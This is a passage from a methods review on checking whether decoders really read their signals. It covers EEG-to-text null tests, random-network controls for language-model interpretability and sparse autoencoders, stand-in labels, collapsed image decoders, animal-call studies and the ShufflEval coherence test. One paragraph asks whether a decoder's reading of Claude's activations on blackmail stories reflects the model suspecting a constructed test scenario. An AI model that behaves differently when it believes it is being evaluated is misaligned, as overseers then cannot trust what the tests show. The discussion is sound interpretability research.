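Teacher forcing roughly triples the score, and the EEG adds nothing to it. With BART, decoders that never received EEG scored slightly higher than those that did. Only T5 without teacher forcing showed a hint of a real effect, about one point, and that gap halved when Jo and colleagues repeated the test with a different mix of reading tasks.

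The outputs are more informative than the scores. One reader was reading a sentence that judged a film neither very good nor monstrously bad. Without teacher forcing, the EEG decoder produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The noise decoder produced a different biography, of a man who had studied at the University of Virginia. Both sentences are fluent and specific but unrelated to the film. With teacher forcing, the two decoders produced the same garbled line, which contained enough correct words to score well.

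These results could mean that EEG carries no usable information about sentences, or that the test was too poor to detect it. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, argue for the second explanation. They tested eight models on the same public recordings and also found no statistical difference between decoding EEG and decoding noise. They blame the data because a person's EEG changes from day to day as attention drifts and electrodes shift, and the public recordings contain no repeats from which a decoder could learn what stays the same.

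They therefore built a new benchmark, COFETT, for which two volunteers read sentences and then silently recalled them over eight days. Each sentence appeared either 4 or 16 times. The decoder now had to predict the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the sentence's meaning, rather than write text. Its score was the correlation between the predicted numbers and the real ones. The best model scored 0.17 with EEG and 0.07 with noise. EEG's advantage over noise almost disappeared when the team replaced the repeated sentences with new ones.

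This is better evidence than the earlier studies offered, because the decoder beat a noise baseline without teacher forcing. But 0.17 is a weak correlation, and when the team went back to scoring words, EEG and noise scored almost the same (14.4 against 14.2 for the decoder based on BART). In the experiment that measured the value of more data, the test recordings were the last two repeats of sentences that could also appear in training, and adding sentences from outside that set didn't help. COFETT may therefore show only that a decoder can partly recognise a familiar sentence, not that it can read a new one. Zhang, Bao and colleagues estimate by linear extrapolation that performance close to machine translation would take about 700 repeats per sentence.

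### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

With language models, researchers can also keep the input the same and replace the trained network with an untrained one. The untrained network has the same architecture but random weights, so it has learned nothing. Any method for explaining what a network has learned should find nothing to explain in it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries this on BERT, an older language model, using film reviews. The first test, which is close to the original dead salmon study, runs 300 sentences through a BERT with random weights and looks for directions in the activations that correlate with whether the review is positive. Several directions pass the usual significance threshold, but a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them.

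A simple classifier trained on the same random activations also predicts the sentiment better than guessing, and no correction removes this effect. The information was probably already in the input words. Even a random network treats a word the same way each time, so the classifier can learn which words go with which sentiment.

The right comparison is therefore with other random networks instead of with guessing. The paper trains a classifier on the real BERT and on 100 randomly reset copies, then counts how many copies do at least as well as the original. The p-value is

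(1 + number of copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies can give a p-value below 0.05, so the test takes little compute. Every layer of the real BERT beat guessing by a wide margin on sentiment, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Only the middle layers were distinguishable from them on part-of-speech labeling.

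Other claims survive this kind of test. A third experiment used a classifier to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations. The word representations at the model's input already accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to 38% by the end, but the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. Training therefore improved the predictions, though by far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

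Sparse autoencoders need a more elaborate test, because an SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. Researchers usually have a language model write the label, or explanation, for each feature. A language model then grades the explanation, in one of three ways:

- In *simulation*, it uses the explanation to predict how active the feature will be on each word. The score is the correlation with the real values. This is slow and expensive.
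- In *detection*, it picks out which passages from a mixed set activate the feature.
- In *fuzzing*, it receives passages with some words highlighted and decides whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature.

For the last two, a common score is the probability that the grader ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. This score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading.

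Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on three kinds of random network: the model before its first training step, a trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, and a trained model with all its weights replaced in this way except its word representations. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens and scored 100 of its features.

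For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random networks overlapped. The random networks scored relatively low at the smallest model sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations were also broadly similar for both.

One of the random features, for example, responded to "Stark", whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or the company Stark Raving Solutions. That pattern is easy to find in a network where each word has its own list of numbers. But the language model's explanation described nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something", even though the handful of passages it was based on shared only a string of letters.

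These results do not show that SAE features are meaningless. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture much more from trained networks, even though the average scores do not show it. They found a difference with another measure. For each feature, they calculated the share *p* of its total activation that fell on each distinct token, and then the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is 0 if the feature responds to a single token and grows as the activation spreads over many. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random networks. Some features in trained networks had both high entropy and a good explanation, but few in random networks did.

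People cite high scores as evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model learned, but the scores alone cannot support that claim, because an untrained network can produce equally high ones. This does not make the original scores wrong. If a random feature responds to "papers" and the explanation mentions "papers", the explanation is accurate and should score well.

### How much of the score needs the signal

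Zhang and colleagues propose turning the null test for brain decoders into a number, which they call *neural dependence*. One runs the finished decoder on the scan that belongs with each target, then again on a scan from a different trial, with all the generator's random choices held the same. Neural dependence is the drop in the average score:

Λ = score with the right scan − score with the wrong scan

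The share of the decoder's apparent success that depends on having the right scan is Λ divided by the first score minus the chance score.

The whale decoder from the previous section illustrates this, with sound in place of a scan. With a good microphone, it was right 72% of the time. It answers "socialising" when it detects a coda, which happens in 38% of minutes, and "feeding" otherwise. Given the sound from a randomly chosen minute, it would be right 0.38 × 0.30 + 0.62 × 0.60 of the time, or 49%, so Λ is 23 points. With the cable cut, it is right 60% of the time whether the minute is the correct one or a random one, so Λ is zero.

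However, always answering "feeding" without using the recording would be right 60% of the time, so the recording adds only 12 points to the decoder's accuracy, not 23. The wrong recording lowers accuracy more than having no recording would, because the decoder still relies on it. Λ therefore measures how much a decoder relies on its signal. Measuring how much the signal helps requires a second baseline, such as the decoders that Jo's team both trained and tested on noise.

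The choice of wrong scan matters even more. With ten categories, the decoder that recovers only a picture's category scores 95% on the two-picture test. When it gets a scan from a random other trial, its score falls to about 50%, so its entire success appears to come from the brain. When it gets a scan from another picture in the same category, such as a different giraffe, it still scores 95%, and Λ is zero. Zhang and colleagues call this second version the *within-category null* and recommend reporting both.

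They describe neural dependence as a diagnostic quantity, not a validated metric. Nobody has yet established how often it misses a real effect or indicates a false one. They also examined whether ten existing studies of mental imagery had reported a suitable null test. One had done so in a form readers could fully check, five had done so partly, and four had not.

Null tests differ in how much of the real input they leave intact, and the ones that leave more are harder to pass:

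| What the decoder receives | What the input still contains | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Nothing from the subject | The output ignores the input |
| Each voxel shuffled separately | Each voxel's normal range | The decoder only needs values of a normal size |
| A scan from another trial | A real brain pattern | Any real scan would do as well |
| A scan from another trial in the same category | A real pattern and the right category | The decoder recovers only the category |

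The experiments on SAEs show that an easy null test can mislead. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which a trained model received a new random list of numbers each time a word occurred, so two occurrences of "papers" had different numbers. The fuzzing scores fell to near chance. A team that ran only this control could have reported that its scores passed a null test, even though the random networks passed it too.

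The right null depends on the claim, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing one that matches the alternative explanation to be excluded. Resetting a network's layers while keeping its word representations tests whether the information was already in those representations. Rotating the activations at random preserves everything a linear classifier could find but scrambles the individual neurons, so it can test claims about what particular neurons do. Partly trained copies can show when something appeared during training.

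The same ladder of tests would suit animal decoders. The simplest test could be to give an audio-language model a recording of rain and ask what the call means. A model that answers "alarm call" has invented it, but a developer can teach a model to reject rain without improving its understanding of birds. A call from the wrong species is a harder test, but the result is also harder to interpret, since alarm calls from different species may really sound alike. For *WhaleLM*, which uses earlier codas to predict behaviour, a stricter test would be to replace those codas with an exchange between the same whales from another day when they were doing the same thing. If the predictions stayed as accurate, the decoder would be recognising the whales' general situation and using nothing specific to the original exchange.

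### What a pass leaves open

A decoder can depend heavily on its signal and still misdescribe it, because the signal may contain something other than the state of interest. Zhang and colleagues describe an early EEG dataset in which volunteers looked at pictures from 40 categories, with all the pictures of a category shown in one block. EEG drifts slowly over a session, so each block had its own electrical signature whatever was on the screen. When other researchers repeated the experiment with the pictures in rapid, mixed order, the decoder's accuracy fell to chance. The original decoder had relied on when the pictures were shown, but it would still have done badly on noise and on scans from other categories, as a good decoder should.

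Imagery experiments have a similar weakness if the volunteer sees the picture just before imagining it. The decoder may pick up brain activity left over from seeing the picture, and it would still outperform every null in the table.

Some teams now go further and alter the signal gradually. In *NEURONS++*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) nudge the scan in a chosen direction, or delete or amplify the part from a particular brain region, and report that the reconstruction changes in the expected direction. This is more informative than a plain null test because it shows what the decoder responds to as well as whether it responds. But because they alter the recording rather than the brain, the experiment shows how the decoder uses the scan and leaves open how the person uses that activity.

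Scores also cover a whole picture or paragraph at once. A reconstruction may get the giraffe's position from the scan and the trees behind it from the prior, and it will pass even the within-category null. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing does not validate the visual detail in a reconstruction. Checking whether the trees came from the scan requires a separate test.

The NLA's sentence about a "constructed scenario" needs the same test. Replacing the activation with one from a cookery lesson would almost certainly remove the sentence, but that would show only that the NLA had detected the topic. A stricter test would use activations from other blackmail stories, including some that the model had good reason to take as real. If the sentence still appeared for all of them, the NLA probably writes it about blackmail in general. If it appeared only for the contrived stories, the NLA would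 be picking up a real difference between the activations, but that difference might be Claude's suspicion or only a trace of the clumsy writing that makes a story look contrived.

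## Scoring against labels that stand in for the inner state

A null test shows whether a decoder's output depends on its signal. To measure how often the output is right, researchers compare it with a *stand-in label*, something observable that they use in place of the inner state. For a volunteer's mental image, the label may be a picture she memorised earlier. For an animal's call, it is usually what the animal was doing at the time, and for an activation, it is often a property of the input text, such as whether a film review is positive. Most published accuracy figures for decoders are based on stand-in labels.

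### When the worse decoder wins

An invented example shows the danger. Biologists record 1,000 calls from captive bats, half of them beside a feeding tray with a humming motor. They label every call beside the tray "food" and every other call "company". Unknown to them, 150 of the 500 calls beside the tray are also calls for company. Two decoders would do as follows:

| Decoder | Score against the labels | Right about the call |
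|---|---|---|
| Detects the hum of the motor | 100% | 85% |
| Recognises what each call is for | 85% | 100% |

The biologists would prefer the hum detector. Recording a million calls wouldn't change their minds, because both percentages would stay the same and only the margin of error would shrink.

Random labelling errors do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose an assistant mistyped 15% of otherwise correct labels at random. A decoder that is right a fraction *a* of the time would then score 0.85*a* + 0.15(1 − *a*), which is 0.15 + 0.7*a*. Better decoders would still get higher scores, and anyone who knew the assistant's error rate could calculate *a* from the score. The errors in the labels at the tray follow a consistent pattern, which a decoder can learn.

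Zhang and colleagues express this gap formally for mental images. Let *s* be what the volunteer imagines, *c* the stand-in picture and *r* the reconstruction. If *d* is a distance between images, then

|d(r, c) − d(r, s)| ≤ d(c, s)

The error in the score is therefore never larger than the gap between the stand-in and the mental image, but nobody can measure that gap directly. This limit holds only when the score is a true distance. Many studies instead report how often a reconstruction matches the right picture better than a wrong one, or how highly people rate it, and no such limit holds in general for these scores. The error depends on how well a person can imagine things and on how the experimenter prompts her. It doesn't average out over many trials, and a difference in scores between two laboratories may be partly due to differences between their volunteers.

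### Held, recalled and invented images

Zhang and colleagues sort imagery experiments by where the imagined content comes from:

- *Held in mind.* The volunteer sees a picture during the trial and keeps it in mind after it disappears.
- *Recalled.* She memorised the picture before the session and recalls it when a cue, such as a letter, appears.
- *Freely generated.* She gets only a word or description and makes up the image herself.

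The gap between label and state tends to grow down this list, but a small gap creates a different problem. In the largest public EEG dataset on imagery, each trial shows the picture for four seconds before four seconds of imagining, so a decoder can score well by using brain activity left over from the viewing. At the other extreme, a volunteer prompted with "dog" may imagine her own spaniel, and researchers have no picture of it to score against. Zhang and colleagues propose building the prompt from parts, such as "a red square to the left of a blue circle", so that a computer can draw the target by rule. Researchers could then score the decoder against a picture the volunteer had never seen. None of the studies in the review had tried this.

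The best figures for recalled images come from NSD-Imagery, an fMRI dataset in which eight volunteers learned letters standing for six simple shapes, six complex scenes and six concept words. The volunteers then viewed the shapes and scenes in some trials and imagined them in others. Raters again chose between reconstructions from the right scan and from a different brain pattern, so guessing would score 50%. Zhang and colleagues compiled these results from two reports:

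| Decoder | Seen (%) | Imagined (%) | Drop (points) | Drop, shapes and scenes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 84.22 | 78.30 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.13 | 73.95 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| iCNN | 74.52 | 66.15 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| MindEye1 | 84.29 | 73.00 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| MindEye2 | 83.05 | 56.96 | 26.1 | 25.5 |

The published drops range from 5.9 to 26.1 points, but they compare slightly different material because the averages for imagined images include the concept words, which could not be shown as pictures. The last column uses only the shapes and scenes, and its drops range from 4.7 to 25.5 points.

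A drop could have several causes. Imagining produces a weaker signal than seeing, and parts of the brain may represent imagined things differently. The label gap also contributes. If a volunteer remembers a harbour without its boats, a faithful decoder loses marks for leaving them out, while one that adds boats to every harbour scores higher. But all five decoders used scans from the same dataset, so faulty memories can hardly explain why MindEye2 lost over four times as much as MIRAGE. Something about MindEye2 must suit it to seen pictures. The review reports that simpler decoders generally handled imagery better than complex ones on this dataset.

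The gist of an image also seems to survive better than its layout. When MIRAGE moved from seen to imagined pictures, it kept 83% of its lead over chance when scored by human raters, but only 47% when scored by pixel-by-pixel correlation with the memorised picture.

A decoder can even match the label when the state is missing. People with aphantasia cannot form mental images at will. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which Chang's team used activity patterns in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to decode what such people were trying to imagine. The decoding worked as well as it did for other people. In other people, the patterns partly resembled those for seeing the same thing, but the team found no reliable resemblance in people with aphantasia. A score based on the cue for what to imagine would count these results as successful readings of a mental image, even though the people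 report having none.

Horikawa's mind captioning belongs to the middle group when volunteers recall a clip they have watched, and it has a second gap because the labels are crowdworkers' captions. A generated sentence may score badly because the volunteer misremembered the clip or would have described it differently from the crowdworkers. It may also score too well, since "A dog runs along a beach" would match the captions even if she was mostly recalling the colour of the sea. Volunteers had rated how closely the captions matched what they perceived while watching. Asking for the same ratings after recall would give a better label, but it would rely on the volunteer's own report.

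### Decoders confined to their training pictures

When labels fall into a few groups, they also limit what a decoder can output. Many image decoders use *ridge regression*, a form of linear fitting that discourages large weights, to turn a scan into the list of numbers that the generator needs. Every list it predicts is a weighted sum of the lists for the training pictures:

predicted list = m₁z₁ + m₂z₂ + … + m_N z_N

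Here z₁ to z_N are the training lists, and the weights *m* depend on how the new scan compares with the training scans.

Suppose all the training pictures show giraffes or aeroplanes. The lists then form two tight clusters and differ mainly along the line that joins them. The penalty on large weights suppresses the smaller differences between individual giraffes. When a volunteer looks at a teapot, the prediction therefore falls near that line, and the generator produces a giraffe, an aeroplane or a blend of the two. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*. The argument is exact for linear decoders, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as only a rough guide for other decoders.

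Shirakawa's team showed this in practice by applying two decoders, Takagi and Nishimoto's and Brain-Diffuser, to a new dataset, Deeprecon. Both decoders are *text-guided*, meaning they predict numbers that represent a picture's caption and pass them to a generator that draws pictures from text. Both had used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), in which the test pictures belong to much the same 40 or so groups as the training pictures. Deeprecon was designed to avoid that overlap. It had no captions, so the researchers paid crowdworkers to write five for each training picture.

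The output still looked realistic, but it resembled the test pictures much less than before. When volunteers looked at plain geometric shapes, the decoders produced realistic pictures that had little to do with the shapes. The older iCNN method, which adjusts an image until its features in an image-recognition network match those predicted from the scan, gave recognisable results on both datasets.

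Kamitani's laboratory ran this comparison and had also built iCNN and Deeprecon, so the comparison may be biased toward them. The NSD-Imagery ratings give its result some independent support. Brain-Diffuser, a text-guided decoder, beat iCNN by 88% to 73% when volunteers viewed complex scenes, the kind of picture it had trained on, but iCNN won by 76% to 72% when they viewed simple shapes.

Researchers can check for collapse by comparing how varied the predictions are with how varied the targets are. One measure of variety is the *effective dimension*. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along each independent direction, it equals

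(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three directions with equal variance give an effective dimension of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4. If the predictions have a much lower effective dimension than the targets, the decoder is reducing different pictures to the same few types.

Collapse isn't inevitable. In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, decoders learned to handle new kinds of target once the training data contained enough different clusters. An older experiment by Miyawaki's team generalized from little data by breaking the picture into parts. Volunteers viewed 400 random patterns of black and white squares on a 10 by 10 grid, and separate small decoders learned to predict the contrast at each location. The grid allows 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, and together the decoders could reconstruct letters and crosses that had never appeared in training.

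### What a score of 95% can hide

A decoder that has collapsed onto a few categories may still get an excellent score in *pairwise identification*, the test that sets the correct picture against one wrong picture. If it recovers only which of K equally common categories the picture belongs to, its score is

(1/K) × ½ + (1 − 1/K) × 1 = 1 − 1/(2K)

The first term covers wrong pictures from the same category, where the decoder can only guess. The score is 95% with ten categories, as mentioned earlier, and 98.75% with forty. It is slightly higher in a small test because a picture can't be its own wrong alternative. With 100 pictures split evenly into ten categories, each picture shares its category with only 9 of the other 99, so the score is 95.5%.

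The formula also gives little credit for detail. A decoder that recovers the category and also picks the right giraffe over another giraffe 80% of the time would score 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9, or 98%. That is three points more than a decoder that recovers only the category. If every wrong picture came from the same category as the right one, the two would score 80% and 50%.

The decoder can score well without reliably identifying even the category. If it picks the right picture over a wrong one from another category 90% of the time, and guesses when both are from the same category, it still scores 86% with ten categories.

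The choice of scorer also affects the result. Human raters preferred iCNN's reconstructions of imagined pictures to the alternative 66% of the time, while an automated comparison gave 42%. Chance was 50% for both. In another case that Zhang and colleagues discuss, a newer decoder raised identification of imagined natural pictures from 50.4% to 75.6%, but the study scored each decoder with the similarity measure it had been built to maximise, so some of that gain may come from the choice of measure.

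### Toddlers as a test of animal decoders

Animal researchers often have no picture or caption to score against, so they group calls by sound and hope the groups correspond to meanings. In September 2026, news outlets reported that researchers at Tel Aviv University had found a flaw in this approach. *היי עטלף, מה אמרת הרגע?* (2026), an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, identifies the primary paper as *The challenge of decoding animal communication using AI*, which Mor Taub, Yossi Yovel and four colleagues published in *Current Biology*.

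Taub's team used a small set of recordings of toddlers who could not yet talk properly. The children were in distress, calling a parent or asking for food. Adults can partly tell what such sounds mean, so the researchers had a standard they would lack for bats. The paper tested no animals, although headlines such as Xinhua's *AI can recognize animal sound patterns but may miss their meaning* (2026) could suggest otherwise.

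The researchers grouped the recordings with a conventional acoustic method and with two neural networks, one trained on animal sounds and the other on adult speech. The networks did better than the conventional method, but their groups did not consistently match the situations. They sometimes separated sounds with the same message or merged sounds with different ones. According to ynet's *מחקר ישראלי* (2026), the networks also failed to detect the growing urgency across a series of calls, which people hear easily.

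*VoxSpace*, a code repository from co-author Yoav Ram's laboratory, appears to belong to this study. Its categories include *ima* and *aba*, Hebrew for "mum" and "dad". The two sound different, but a toddler can use either to call a parent. The code measures grouping with a *silhouette score*. For a call whose average distance is *a* from others in its category and *b* from those in the nearest other category, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 when they overlap. A second test hides one call's label and guesses it from the labels of the most similar calls. The repository also runs both tests on adult speech, where the researchers expected categories to become clearer from one network layer to the next. Without that comparison, a poor result for toddlers might only mean that the networks or the measures were bad.

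The finding does not show that AI cannot find the meaning, because the networks had no training on toddlers' sounds and the groups they form depend on whatever differs most between recordings, which might be the child's voice. A classifier trained on labelled examples might find a subtler difference that tracks the situation. The standard is also only a stand-in for what the toddler meant, which no one can check. It is based on the circumstances and on what adults hear.

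Yovel accepts that standard on the grounds that a signal's categories are the ones its listeners perceive. In the talk abstract *From Cacophony to Communication* (2026), Yovel argues that groups based on sound alone may be biologically irrelevant unless researchers check them against the animals' behaviour or physiology. Zebra finches give some support, since Scientific American reports that they confused calls with similar meanings but not calls that merely sounded alike.

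### Callers, microphones and observers

With labelled animal data, the risk is the opposite: the score may be too high. *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023) warns that AI algorithms use any available information, so they tend to find spurious correlations. For example, an algorithm might rely on the hum of the feeding tray.

A decoder can also score well by recognising the caller's voice. Suppose biologists record two bats, and 90% of the first bat's calls come from quarrels while 90% of the second's come from meals. A decoder that only tells the bats apart can label the situation correctly 90% of the time. If the biologists choose their test calls at random, both bats will be in the training and test sets, and the decoder will seem to recognise quarrels. With a third bat whose calls come equally from quarrels and meals, the same decoder would be right half the time.

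The remedy is to test on animals, days and places absent from the decoder's training data. Brain researchers make a similar mistake when they cut up a recording before dividing it into training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues mention an EEG study of imagery that split each period of imagining into segments first, so pieces of a single episode could end up in both sets. They advise keeping each episode whole. They also note that people often imagine with their eyes closed and look at pictures with them open. Closing the eyes strengthens the alpha rhythm at the back of the head, and EEG decoders of imagery draw on signals from that area for much of their information, so a decoder that appears to distinguish imagining from seeing may be detecting whether the eyes are closed.

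Splitting the data carefully does not help if the observer's labels are wrong in the same way throughout. A biologist who hears a harsh call between two bats may label it "aggression" because harsh voices mean anger in people. If she also labels the test calls, the decoder scores well by learning to label calls as she does. *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* holds that people will always judge the context of animal signals through their own *umwelt*, the world as their species perceives it. A second biologist's agreement therefore offers limited reassurance, since both are human and may share the same bias.

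### How labels change the scores of lie detectors

Research on lying offers a rare chance to see how much label quality affects published scores, because deliberate deception involves an inner state but experimenters can sometimes check the facts. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 289 reports on programs that classify written or transcribed statements as true or deceptive. Pooled accuracy across 3,653 of these classifiers was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

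Only 36 of the reports (12.46%) used statements that the researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In the largest group, 110 reports, researchers typically told some participants to lie and others to be truthful, but had little control over what the participants said. In another 75, researchers inferred deception from other evidence, such as a court's decision or a rater's impression.

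Loconte and colleagues adjusted for differences between the studies, such as the data source and the type of classifier, and found an accuracy of 82.2% with verifiable labels and 87.9% with labels that followed the instructions but that nobody could verify. With labels inferred from plausible evidence such as court decisions, accuracy was 5.2 percentage points lower than with verifiable ones. Estimated accuracy for the weakest labels was 12.8%, but almost all of these came from online material, so the analysis could not separate the effect of the label from that of the source.

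Random mistakes would explain the drop for inferred labels, as with the mistyped labels for the bats, but not the rise for unverifiable ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that assigning people to lie or tell the truth may separate the two groups more cleanly. Real lies often contain true memories, and honest accounts can contain inventions. A classifier trained on the instructions may therefore be detecting who was told to make something up, which is easier than detecting a lie and less useful to a court.

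These are associations across different studies, so they can't prove that the labels caused the gap. Scoring one set of classifiers on the same statements twice, first against the instructions and then against the verified facts, would settle the question. The review also bears on the problem of familiar callers. Accuracy was 81.1% when researchers trained and tested on parts of one dataset and 76.4% when they tested on a different one. Researchers had tested fewer than a quarter of the models on a different dataset.

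### When a stand-in is enough

When people want to know the label itself, nobody has to show that it tracks an inner state. A ship's captain trying to avoid whales needs to know whether they will surface, not what they mean by a coda. *WhaleLM*'s predictions of behaviour could be useful to that captain, as long as the test recordings resemble the ones available on the ship.

Imperfect labels can also establish that a signal contains information about a state. In an experiment by Reddy's team, which Zhang and colleagues review, classifiers predicted which of four kinds of object a volunteer was seeing or imagining. Those trained on one condition and tested on the other were right 47% and 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Some volunteers may have let their minds wander, but this would normally lower the score, so the result is good evidence that seeing and imagining produce partly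 similar brain activity. The same reasoning would fail for the bats, because the decoder can predict the label from the hum without using the call.

Researchers can also use a stand-in to rank two reconstructions if the gap between the stand-in and the mental image is small enough. Suppose that, on some scale of distance, reconstruction A is 0.3 from the memorised picture and reconstruction B is 0.7, while the volunteer's mental image is at most 0.15 from that picture. A is then at most 0.45 from the mental image and B is at least 0.55, so A is closer whatever exactly she imagined. In general, the difference between the two distances must be more than twice the gap. Researchers can plausibly argue that this holds for a simple shape that the volunteer has memorised thoroughly. They can't for the spaniel, because they have no picture to measure from.

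## Checking whether the account is coherent and can be turned back into the signal

Two kinds of check need no stand-in label. One tests whether a decoder's readings fit together, and the other tests whether the reading alone is enough to recover the signal.

### Shuffling the turns

*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) includes three English translations of one Wikipedia article in Santali, a language of eastern India. One is about the Sarna religion, another is about a railway line in Patna, and the third is about children and wild animals. All three are fluent, but at least two must be made up.

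The *ShufflEval* test makes coherence harder to fake. The decoder translates a conversation one turn at a time, without access to the other turns. A judge then compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns shuffled. If the decoder made up every turn, the original order should read no better than the shuffled one and win about half the time. If the translations reflect the calls and the animals are answering one another, the original order should win more often.

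For a conversation of k turns, the loss is

loss = (1 / (k! − 1)) × Σ ρ(original order, shuffled order)

The sum covers every order except the original. ρ is 1 if the judge rates the shuffled order as more plausible and 0 if not. The score is 1 minus the loss, so guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose a decoder translates three whale calls as (1) "Where are you?", (2) "By the reef." and (3) "I'm coming to you." Three turns have five alternative orders:

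| Order | Text | Judge prefers | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | Where are you? I'm coming to you. By the reef. | Original | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | By the reef. Where are you? I'm coming to you. | Original | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | By the reef. I'm coming to you. Where are you? | Original | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | I'm coming to you. Where are you? By the reef. | Shuffled | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | I'm coming to you. By the reef. Where are you? | Original | 0 |

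The loss is 1/5 and the score is 0.8. The translation may still be perfect, because the fourth order is also a natural conversation.

Six turns have 719 alternative orders, so Paradise and colleagues sample ten. Their judge, the language model GPT-5, compares each pair of texts twice, with their order swapped the second time, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first. The test depends on a good judge. With English Wikipedia paragraphs, GPT-5 picked the original order 96% of the time, but the older GPT-3.5 did so only 61% of the time.

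### Trials on languages with a known translation

To test whether the score tracks real accuracy, Paradise and colleagues used languages for which they had a reference to compare against. Fifteen OpenAI models translated ten Wikipedia articles from each of ten languages with little data, taking the first six paragraphs of each article one at a time. GPT-4 then rated every translation from 0 to 100 against the English version of the article. The team repeated the experiment with ten languages that GPT-5 had invented to be unlike human ones, but had the models translate sentence by sentence.

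The table shows how closely ShufflEval agreed with those ratings, as a correlation:

| Averages compared across | Wikipedia languages | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For individual Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54. A score based on ten comparisons is noisy. If the comparisons were independent, a translation with no order in it would still win seven or more about 17% of the time. The ratings are noisy too, because the English articles are often not translations of the originals. ShufflEval therefore seems better at ranking decoders than at judging a particular translation.

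Even the 0.96 probably overstates how well the method works. The translators ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and any score that rises with a model's general ability would rank them in much the same order. None of the trials involved an animal, and for the invented languages, each translator received a full description of the language and its culture, which nobody has for whales.

The method can also give a correct decoder a low score. Paradise and colleagues imagine a herd of cows who mostly repeat "I'm here. Where are you?" Shuffling hardly changes such a conversation, so even a perfect translation would score only about 0.5.

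A bad decoder can also pass. If every turn began with a number, a decoder that recovered only the numbers would get a perfect score. Anyone reading its output would notice, but subtler cues could have the same effect. If bats' calls got louder as a quarrel went on, a decoder that turned loudness into stronger language would produce a convincing, escalating argument, whatever the bats were quarrelling about.

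The safeguard also depends on translating each turn in isolation, because a decoder that receives the whole conversation can make up a story that runs in order. That requirement excludes decoders that need earlier calls to interpret the current one, as people often need the previous sentence to understand "So did I."

Paradise and colleagues also compare learning from recordings with learning from experiments on animals, which cost more and can disturb them. Suppose one recording costs a fraction ε of one experiment, and researchers who only record get a quarter of the budget. Even if each experiment is as informative as a perfect yes-or-no question, the decoder chosen from recordings will, with 99% probability, have a loss no more than

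√(ε × (6 + 40/n))

above that of the decoder chosen with n experiments. If ε is 1/2,400 and n is large, the difference is at most 0.05. That matters little while decoders are still poor, but it could matter once they become accurate. The "loss" here is whatever score the researchers have chosen. If they choose ShufflEval, the theorem says that recordings are enough to find a decoder that scores well on ShufflEval, and it leaves open whether that decoder translates correctly.

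### Sequences too short to get wrong

Grammar raises a similar problem. A *parser* links the units of a sequence into a tree, as when a grammarian links a verb to its object. Linguists can check the tree for a human sentence against one drawn by an expert, but there are no experts on the grammar of chimpanzee calls. *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Hobaiter and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can still put a lower limit on a parser's accuracy.

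A sequence of n units has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, and a tree uses n − 1 of them. A tree drawn at random therefore includes any given correct link with probability

(n − 1) / (n(n − 1)/2) = 2/n

A parser that guesses at random gets every link right in a sequence of two units, 67% of them with three units, 50% with four, and 10% in a sentence of twenty words. In 25 of the 31 primate species for which Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues had figures, the longest recorded vocal sequence has two or three units. On average, a random parser would get 51% of the links right in gelada calls and 79% in chimpanzee calls, compared with about 13% in human sentences. Without the two-unit sequences, which no parser can get wrong, the primate figures fall to 41% and 57%. The researchers conclude that any parser better than chance must be quite accurate on these species.

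The arithmetic is right, but the baseline is high because of the length of the sequences, just as the whale decoder with the cut cable scored 60% because of how often whales feed. Getting the whole tree right is harder. Among sequences of three or more calls, a random parser would do so for 21% of the chimpanzee sequences and 9% of the gelada ones.

The calculation also assumes that every sequence has exactly one correct tree. If a chimpanzee grunts and then screams, the parser will link the two calls even if they are unrelated. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues point out that earlier units help predict later ones in gelada calls and chimpanzee gestures, so a parser would have something to learn. But this predictability shows only that the sequences contain information, not that they have a grammar.

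Short sequences are no help to ShufflEval. A conversation of two turns has only one alternative order, so a single comparison decides the score.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

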